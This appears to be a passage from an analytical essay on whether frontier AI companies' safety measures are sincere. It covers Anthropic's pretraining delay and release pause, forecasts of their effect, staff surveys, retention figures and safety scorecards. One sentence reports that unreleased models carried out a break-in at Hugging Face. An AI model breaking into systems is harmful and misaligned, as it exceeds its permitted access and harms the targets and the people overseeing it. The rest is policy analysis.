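Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and might extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by then, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). It had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model in research on making future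 models more capable, a measure Amodei called an experiment.

Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to safety and security work. Dozens had already moved, with no date set for their return. Under a coalition model, these moves would also affect the company's next internal dispute, because people who work on safety tend to argue for it.

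All of this goes further than Anthropic's earlier documents.

| | What Anthropic would do alone | What it would do only with others |
|---|---|---|
| **February framework** | Publish risk reports and goals; delay a highly capable model while clearly ahead | Delay until it matched careful competitors |
| **September essay** | Admit outside evaluators | Limit the speed of progress |
| **October filing, as Mowshowitz reads it** | Admit outside evaluators | Everything else |
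| **November essay** | Delay pretraining, hold back general releases, wait 14 days | Wait 60 to 90 days, if a law required it |

In February Anthropic argued that restraint by one company could make the world less safe. Nine months later it delayed a model anyway, although it had no clear lead. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Such incidents had prompted OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's own in the late summer.

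Under the invented figures used earlier, an observer who began at even odds would be 86 percent confident that Anthropic's preference was real after a costly delay of this kind, compared with 60 percent after a delay that followed an incident.

Those numbers are based on the assumption that the delay was expensive. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter, or about $1.3 billion a week, according to Mowshowitz. If a late model cost it 5 percent of revenue for six weeks (an invented share), it would lose about $390 million, which is a lot of money but small compared with the $131 billion it had on hand. The greater risk was to its competitive position. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

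Anthropic's shares had dipped below their $83 listing price the week before the delay was announced, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, and they rose by about 7 or 8 percent in early trading after the announcement. The rise can't be attributed to the delay alone, because the essay contained other news and rumours about an Anthropic breakthrough in breaking encryption were circulating that weekend. Still, it suggests that shareholders didn't see the delay as a disaster. Amodei could hardly have counted on that reaction when the company decided on the delay, though he wrote only that it had decided "recently", and outsiders can't tell whether that was before or after the shares went on sale.

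The laws Amodei asked for could hurt Anthropic more than the delay. He wanted the government to be able to block internal training runs as well as releases. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him opposing a federal law that would override most state rules, and arguing that a company should remain liable for careless harm even if it had complied with every AI regulation. A company that only wanted to look responsible could have asked for rules that protected it from lawsuits. OpenAI had supported such a bill in Illinois that spring.

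### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how much Anthropic's measures would delay more dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 6 percent of its length, although the group thought this estimate was slightly too low. The main reason is that Anthropic's researchers can use the six weeks to improve their methods with the models they already have, so the next model starts later but with better methods.

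If Anthropic keeps it up, the 14-day wait does more, because it applies to each new model. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran their own calculation in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, but they used the AI Futures Project's model, so the two sets of estimates aren't independent.

| | Lifland: full automation of AI research | Lifland: automation of nearly all white-collar work | Gould and Bostock: superintelligence |
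|---|---|---|---|
| **14-day wait** | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| **Longer wait proposed for the law** | about 2 months later (60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months later (60 to 90 days) | 126 days later (60 days) |

Even the longer wait is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for in September. Lifland's group supports it but would rather pause AI research and use the time to negotiate with China. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the November essay, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

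These estimates measure the benefit to the world, but the cost test depends on what Anthropic gives up. A company can give up a lot for a measure that does almost nothing for anyone else, so a small effect is weak evidence of insincerity. It does count against the idea that Anthropic wants a slowdown above all, because a company with that aim would have slowed its research rather than delayed the start of one training run.

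### Why Anthropic held back

Pressure on Anthropic had grown all autumn. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, with Coxon among the speakers. Nolan presented part of the November essay as an answer to such concerns. But most of the protesters were outsiders, and Anthropic's own staff are not known to have demanded a delay. Amodei may also have been thinking of recruits, since he believes many of them choose Anthropic for its responsible practices.

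The behaviour of its main rival may matter more. OpenAI had paused its most capable training in September and then held back a flagship model, so Anthropic risked less by slowing down in November than it would have in February. The commenter who gave odds on superintelligence made this point, and added that Chinese companies seemed to be falling further behind. On that reading, Anthropic did more or less what its framework had promised, becoming more careful once its competitors had. Fudenberg and Koh's two profit-seeking firms might do the same. If profit alone could have led Anthropic to delay, an observer should be less than 86 percent confident that its preference was real.

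Anthropic may also have delayed the model to improve security, but any shareholder would want it to protect the weights of its next model. The part of the delay spent on alignment is better evidence of a preference for safety.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to in ways outsiders can't see. The Trump administration made the company suspend two models for several weeks in the summer, which is an example of the last kind. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) described the company's position by June as impossible.

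Another reader of StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway, in which case the delay was part of the normal cycle. Someone replied that an employee would blow the whistle on a pretence like that. Anthropic's staff are unusually free to do so, and the evaluators it has let in could check the training schedule.

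## Evidence across companies: staff views, retention and kept promises

Anthropic employees would probably expose a sham delay, but nobody outside the company knows how many of them wanted a real one. At OpenAI and Google, too, most evidence of staff opinion comes from the letters, donations and resignations of people who felt strongly enough to act. A survey of frontier company employees with a known sample and response rate would be better evidence, but none appears to have come out by early December 2026.

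### Surveys of staff

The nearest substitute is a survey by Movchan Agency. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82 percent of the "AI workers" who answered had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. More than half had done so more than once. Asked why, 42 percent cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40 percent cited fear of losing equity. Seventy-two percent said they would support a memorandum to pause AI capabilities.

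"AI workers" is a much wider group than the staff of frontier companies. The 82 percent also includes concerns about capability and accuracy, so an engineer who kept quiet about an exaggerated sales demonstration counts the same as one who kept quiet about a model they feared was dangerous. And people with a grievance are more likely to answer a survey about grievances. If only 40 percent of AI workers had ever kept quiet, but they were seven times as likely as the others to respond, the result would still be 82 percent.

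The support for a pause in Movchan's survey is hard to reconcile with the response to the July letter, which asked for much less. Even at Anthropic, fewer than one in ten employees signed it. Answering a survey takes less courage than signing a public letter, so many employees at these companies may support a pause without saying so publicly. Or Movchan's respondents may not be representative of the companies' employees.

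The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit, has designed a survey for the relevant population, staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers barriers to speaking up and how companies evaluate concerns. AIWI recruits through channels it can verify and includes trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer. Respondents needn't name their employer, and AIWI has promised not to compare or rank companies. That promise should make people more willing to answer, but it also means the results won't show whether staff at one company are more worried, or more afraid to say so, than staff at another.

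Surveys of the whole field can't fill the gap. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that University College London researchers surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and found little concern about an existential threat. Hubinger and Marks described something very different at Anthropic. Frontier companies may attract people who already fear AI, or their employees may become more worried once they see unreleased models.

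### Two reports from unnamed sources

Two Axios articles from the autumn of 2026 describe opinion inside the companies more directly. In the first, published on October 2, Curi wrote that a small group of elite researchers had become nearly as influential in the debate over AI safety as Altman or Amodei. An OpenAI investor said that chief executives had to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep such people. Someone close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that the company was no longer leading on policy. A White House official disagreed and called the company an incredible partner.

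Curi also reported that researchers had complicated Anthropic's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon after the company and the Pentagon clashed early in the year. No known staff threat preceded Amodei's refusal in February. So the researchers may have had little influence on the original decision and still have made it harder for the company to back down later.

People close to the companies gave Curi another explanation for the change in policy: executives had adapted to a political backlash and closer scrutiny of safety incidents, and were trying to shape regulation because some now looked inevitable. Both this and the first explanation could be true, since an executive who expects regulation anyway loses little by supporting the bill researchers want.

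The second article, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), appeared on November 24. It cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, who said that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Another option under debate was to stop releasing frontier models to the public and use them only inside the company. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would put profits first.

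These positions would require the companies to give up very different amounts. A company that withheld a model would lose sales, but it could still use the model to build the next one, so it could withhold models and keep racing. Withholding wouldn't remove the danger either, because unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face break-in. A divided staff is also easier to manage than a united one, because leaders who want to go on training can side with the insiders who think the problem is fixable.

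Neither company denied the division in its reply. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". The spokesperson also pointed to a delay in pretraining, apparently the one that Amodei announced six days later. The article therefore can't have caused that delay, but the arguments it described might have contributed.

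Two dozen sources are enough to show that people disagree and what their positions are, provided the sources aren't all repeating the same few conversations, but too few to show how many people hold each position. Anthropic and OpenAI together had about 16,000 employees on LinkedIn in July, so even 25 current employees would be less than 0.2 percent of them, and some of the people who spoke to Mills worked elsewhere. Readers also can't check whether a source wanted to embarrass a manager or influence a pending decision.

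Retelling makes the numbers even less reliable. Within hours, Marcus (2026) had changed the "sources" to "dozens of employees" in *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking*. A reader who saw only that version would think all the evidence came from inside the companies.

Similar reports also appeared earlier. In March 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a government-commissioned report whose co-author found the level of concern among workers "difficult to overstate". If journalists can find alarmed employees in any year, another such article is weak evidence that alarm has grown. The 2026 account is more persuasive where it is specific and where named people support it. Hubinger had already said publicly that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and OpenAI had shelved a model that failed its alignment tests.

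The two Axios articles seem to disagree about how much power staff have, but they cover different subjects. The first is mostly about bills, donations and negotiations with Washington, and describes researchers who can challenge executives. The second is about training and release, and describes employees who fear that executives will ignore them. This fits the earlier bargaining example, in which staff had three times as much weight over words as over policy. The choice of sources might also explain the difference, since officials annoyed with OpenAI may exaggerate its researchers' power and worried employees may underestimate their own.

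### Who stays and who leaves

Researchers of every kind change employers often, so any single exit is hard to interpret. Lilian Weng ran safety systems at OpenAI until she left in 2024 and co-founded Thinking Machines. She left that company in the summer of 2026, saying she wanted a more focused position, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Days later, The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement. The reported return would be hard to explain if she had first left to protest OpenAI's haste.

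Two firms have published turnover figures by company. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) measured employee retention. Fortune (2025) reports its rates, which cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still there two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. OODA Loop reports SignalFire's ratios of engineers hired to engineers lost. The British company Zeki Data used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026).

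| | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Engineers hired per engineer lost (SignalFire) | Researchers and advanced engineers hired per one lost (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 80% | 2.68 | 22 in 2025 |
| **OpenAI** | 67% | 2.18 | 5.7 in 2025 |
| **Meta** | 64% | 2.07 | 3 in 2025 |
| **Google** | 78% (DeepMind) | 1.17 | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 (DeepMind) |

The two sets of ratios put the companies in the same order, but Anthropic's ratio is eight times as high in one set as in the other. The firms counted different jobs over different periods. A hiring ratio also depends on how fast a company grows, so it exaggerates staff loyalty at a young company. Zeki estimated that research and engineering headcount grew by roughly 97 percent a year at OpenAI and 152 percent at Anthropic. Combined with the ratios, these growth rates imply that about 21 people left OpenAI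 in a year for every 100 there at the start, compared with 7 at Anthropic. This suggests that OpenAI's researchers were about three times as likely to leave, but the estimate is rough because the growth rates and ratios don't cover exactly the same period.

These figures could support the view that safety practices attract talent, since Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic for that reason. TechRepublic also reports that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse. But Anthropic's shares were becoming enormously valuable over the same years, and the turnover data can't show whether employees were motivated by safety or by their stock options.

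Current and former DeepMind staff gave Nolan reasons for leaving that had little to do with safety. They mentioned richer offers, shares in rivals before a stock market listing, low morale and frustration over Google's place in the AI race. Some researchers also disliked the shift from open-ended science to commercial products. A quarter of those who left DeepMind in the year to August went to Anthropic, but the reasons staff gave suggest that safety was not the main motive.

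Neither firm separates safety staff from other researchers, so there is no direct way to tell whether safety staff leave more often. The best available comparison is crude. If 67 percent of OpenAI's employees remain after two years, about 18 percent leave each year. Kokotajlo, a critic of the company, counted that it had lost nearly half of its AGI safety staff by August 2024. If his count is roughly right, safety staff very likely left at an unusually high rate that year.

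Showing that people leave because of a safety statement would take even more evidence, including departure rates for other researchers. Suppose that 4 percent of safety staff normally leave in a quarter and 8 percent leave in the quarter after a cautious statement. If departures among other researchers rose from 5 to 9 percent in the same quarter, a share sale or a rival's hiring campaign would be a likelier cause than dissatisfaction with the statement.

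### Scores for White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House. Nine more joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models for dangerous behaviour. A company got a point for an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it complied. OpenAI scored 83.3 percent, Anthropic 80.0, Google 76.7 and Meta 66.7. The average for all 16 companies was about 53 percent.

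The order of the top three means very little, since each leads the next by only one indicator. Two of the researchers scored every item independently and at first disagreed on about a quarter of them, or roughly seven indicators per company.

The scores also measure disclosure more than conduct. A company could keep a promise privately and get no credit, which may partly explain why 11 of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights. It could also get credit for something it would have done anyway. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but doing so also helps advertise the models. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that they gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other behaviour contradicted those steps.

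OpenAI scored highest on the White House commitments at the end of the year in which it closed the Superalignment team and lost much of its AGI safety staff. These facts may be consistent, because the commitments did not include the computing power that OpenAI promised but failed to deliver. OpenAI fell short on five indicators, including empowering its trust and safety teams. Google was one of only two companies to pass that indicator, because it had built its own teams' assessments into its process for launching models. Anthropic, whose staff are more outspoken than Google's, did not pass it.

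### The 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader and more recent. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, including answers to a questionnaire. Seven experts graded each company in six areas covering 37 indicators. On a scale where an A is 4.0, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01, Meta 1.32 and xAI 0.65.

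The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own as their models approached dangerous capabilities. It also judged that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match what their companies did commercially and the laws they supported. The panel did not name Anthropic in this second criticism.

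The grades are judgments by people with their own views, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. One of the seven graders was Sneha Revanur, the president of Encode, whose colleague OpenAI had subpoenaed. The grades also measure how good a company's practices are, not whether it keeps its promises, so a company that did nothing would get an F even if it had promised nothing.

The closing date matters more than the panel's makeup, because the experts graded the companies before OpenAI paused training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and before Anthropic delayed its next model. Both companies weakened their written promises to pause, then held back anyway within months. Anyone relying on the text of their frameworks in June would have expected less restraint than the companies showed that autumn.

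### Do outspoken staff go with kept promises?

The share of employees who signed the July letter is a rough measure of how outspoken each company's staff are.

| | Signed the July letter | White House commitments met | Safety index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 9.8% | 80.0% | 2.66 |
| **OpenAI** | 3.3% | 83.3% | 2.28 |
| **Google** | 1.9% (DeepMind) | 76.7% | 2.01 (DeepMind) |
| **Meta** | No separate figure | 66.7% | 1.32 |
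| **xAI** | No separate figure | Made no commitments in the 2023 round | 0.65 |

Meta and xAI probably belong at the bottom of the first column too. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind had supplied 1,095 signatures by the evening of July 28, and the letter's website later showed a total of 1,171, so fewer than 80 had come from everyone else by then. The safety index would then follow the same order as the signatures. But only three companies were measured, and two unrelated rankings of three companies would match one time in six.

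Part of the match also comes from how the index is scored. Three of its four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, so a company that lets its employees speak freely gets a better grade for that reason alone. The causation could also be reversed, since careful companies may attract outspoken people or be less inclined to punish them.

The promise to pause is a more demanding test because a company that keeps it could fall behind its competitors. All four companies that had made such a promise retreated from it, including Anthropic, whose staff are the most outspoken. That favours the structural view, on which competition matters more than who works at a company. Companies with outspoken staff seem to have better documents and disclose more, but having such staff did not preserve the most demanding written promise.

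Less internal information leaks from Google, Meta and xAI, and the silence means something different at each company. Google's internal disagreement is partly public. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025) reports that DeepMind's leaders regularly discussed extreme risks in interviews while Google's leaders did not, and that the company's own communications rarely mentioned them. Hassabis's warnings may therefore have reflected the views of one part of Google.

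That part has since lost influence. Nolan reports that in August 2026 Hassabis said he would give up day-to-day control of DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Jeff Dean, who had supported Anthropic's limits on military use, left the same month to launch a startup. If warnings from DeepMind become rarer under Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over its operations, the earlier warnings probably depended more on Hassabis than on any settled view at Google.

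Silence from Meta's staff is weak evidence that they are content. The Future of Life Institute rated the company's whistleblowing policy as reasonable on paper but found that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. Meta still rose from sixth to fourth in the institute's ranking, partly because of a more detailed safety framework. Approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe can explain that framework even if staff applied no pressure.

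xAI is the hardest company to fit into the coalition model. The panel found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there, so no safety faction should be pulling the company's words away from its policy. Yet it was one of the three companies whose messages diverged from their conduct. That looks more like decoupling, in which a company speaks mainly to reassure outsiders. The evidence is thin, since xAI did not return the institute's questionnaire and the panel had to rely on public material.
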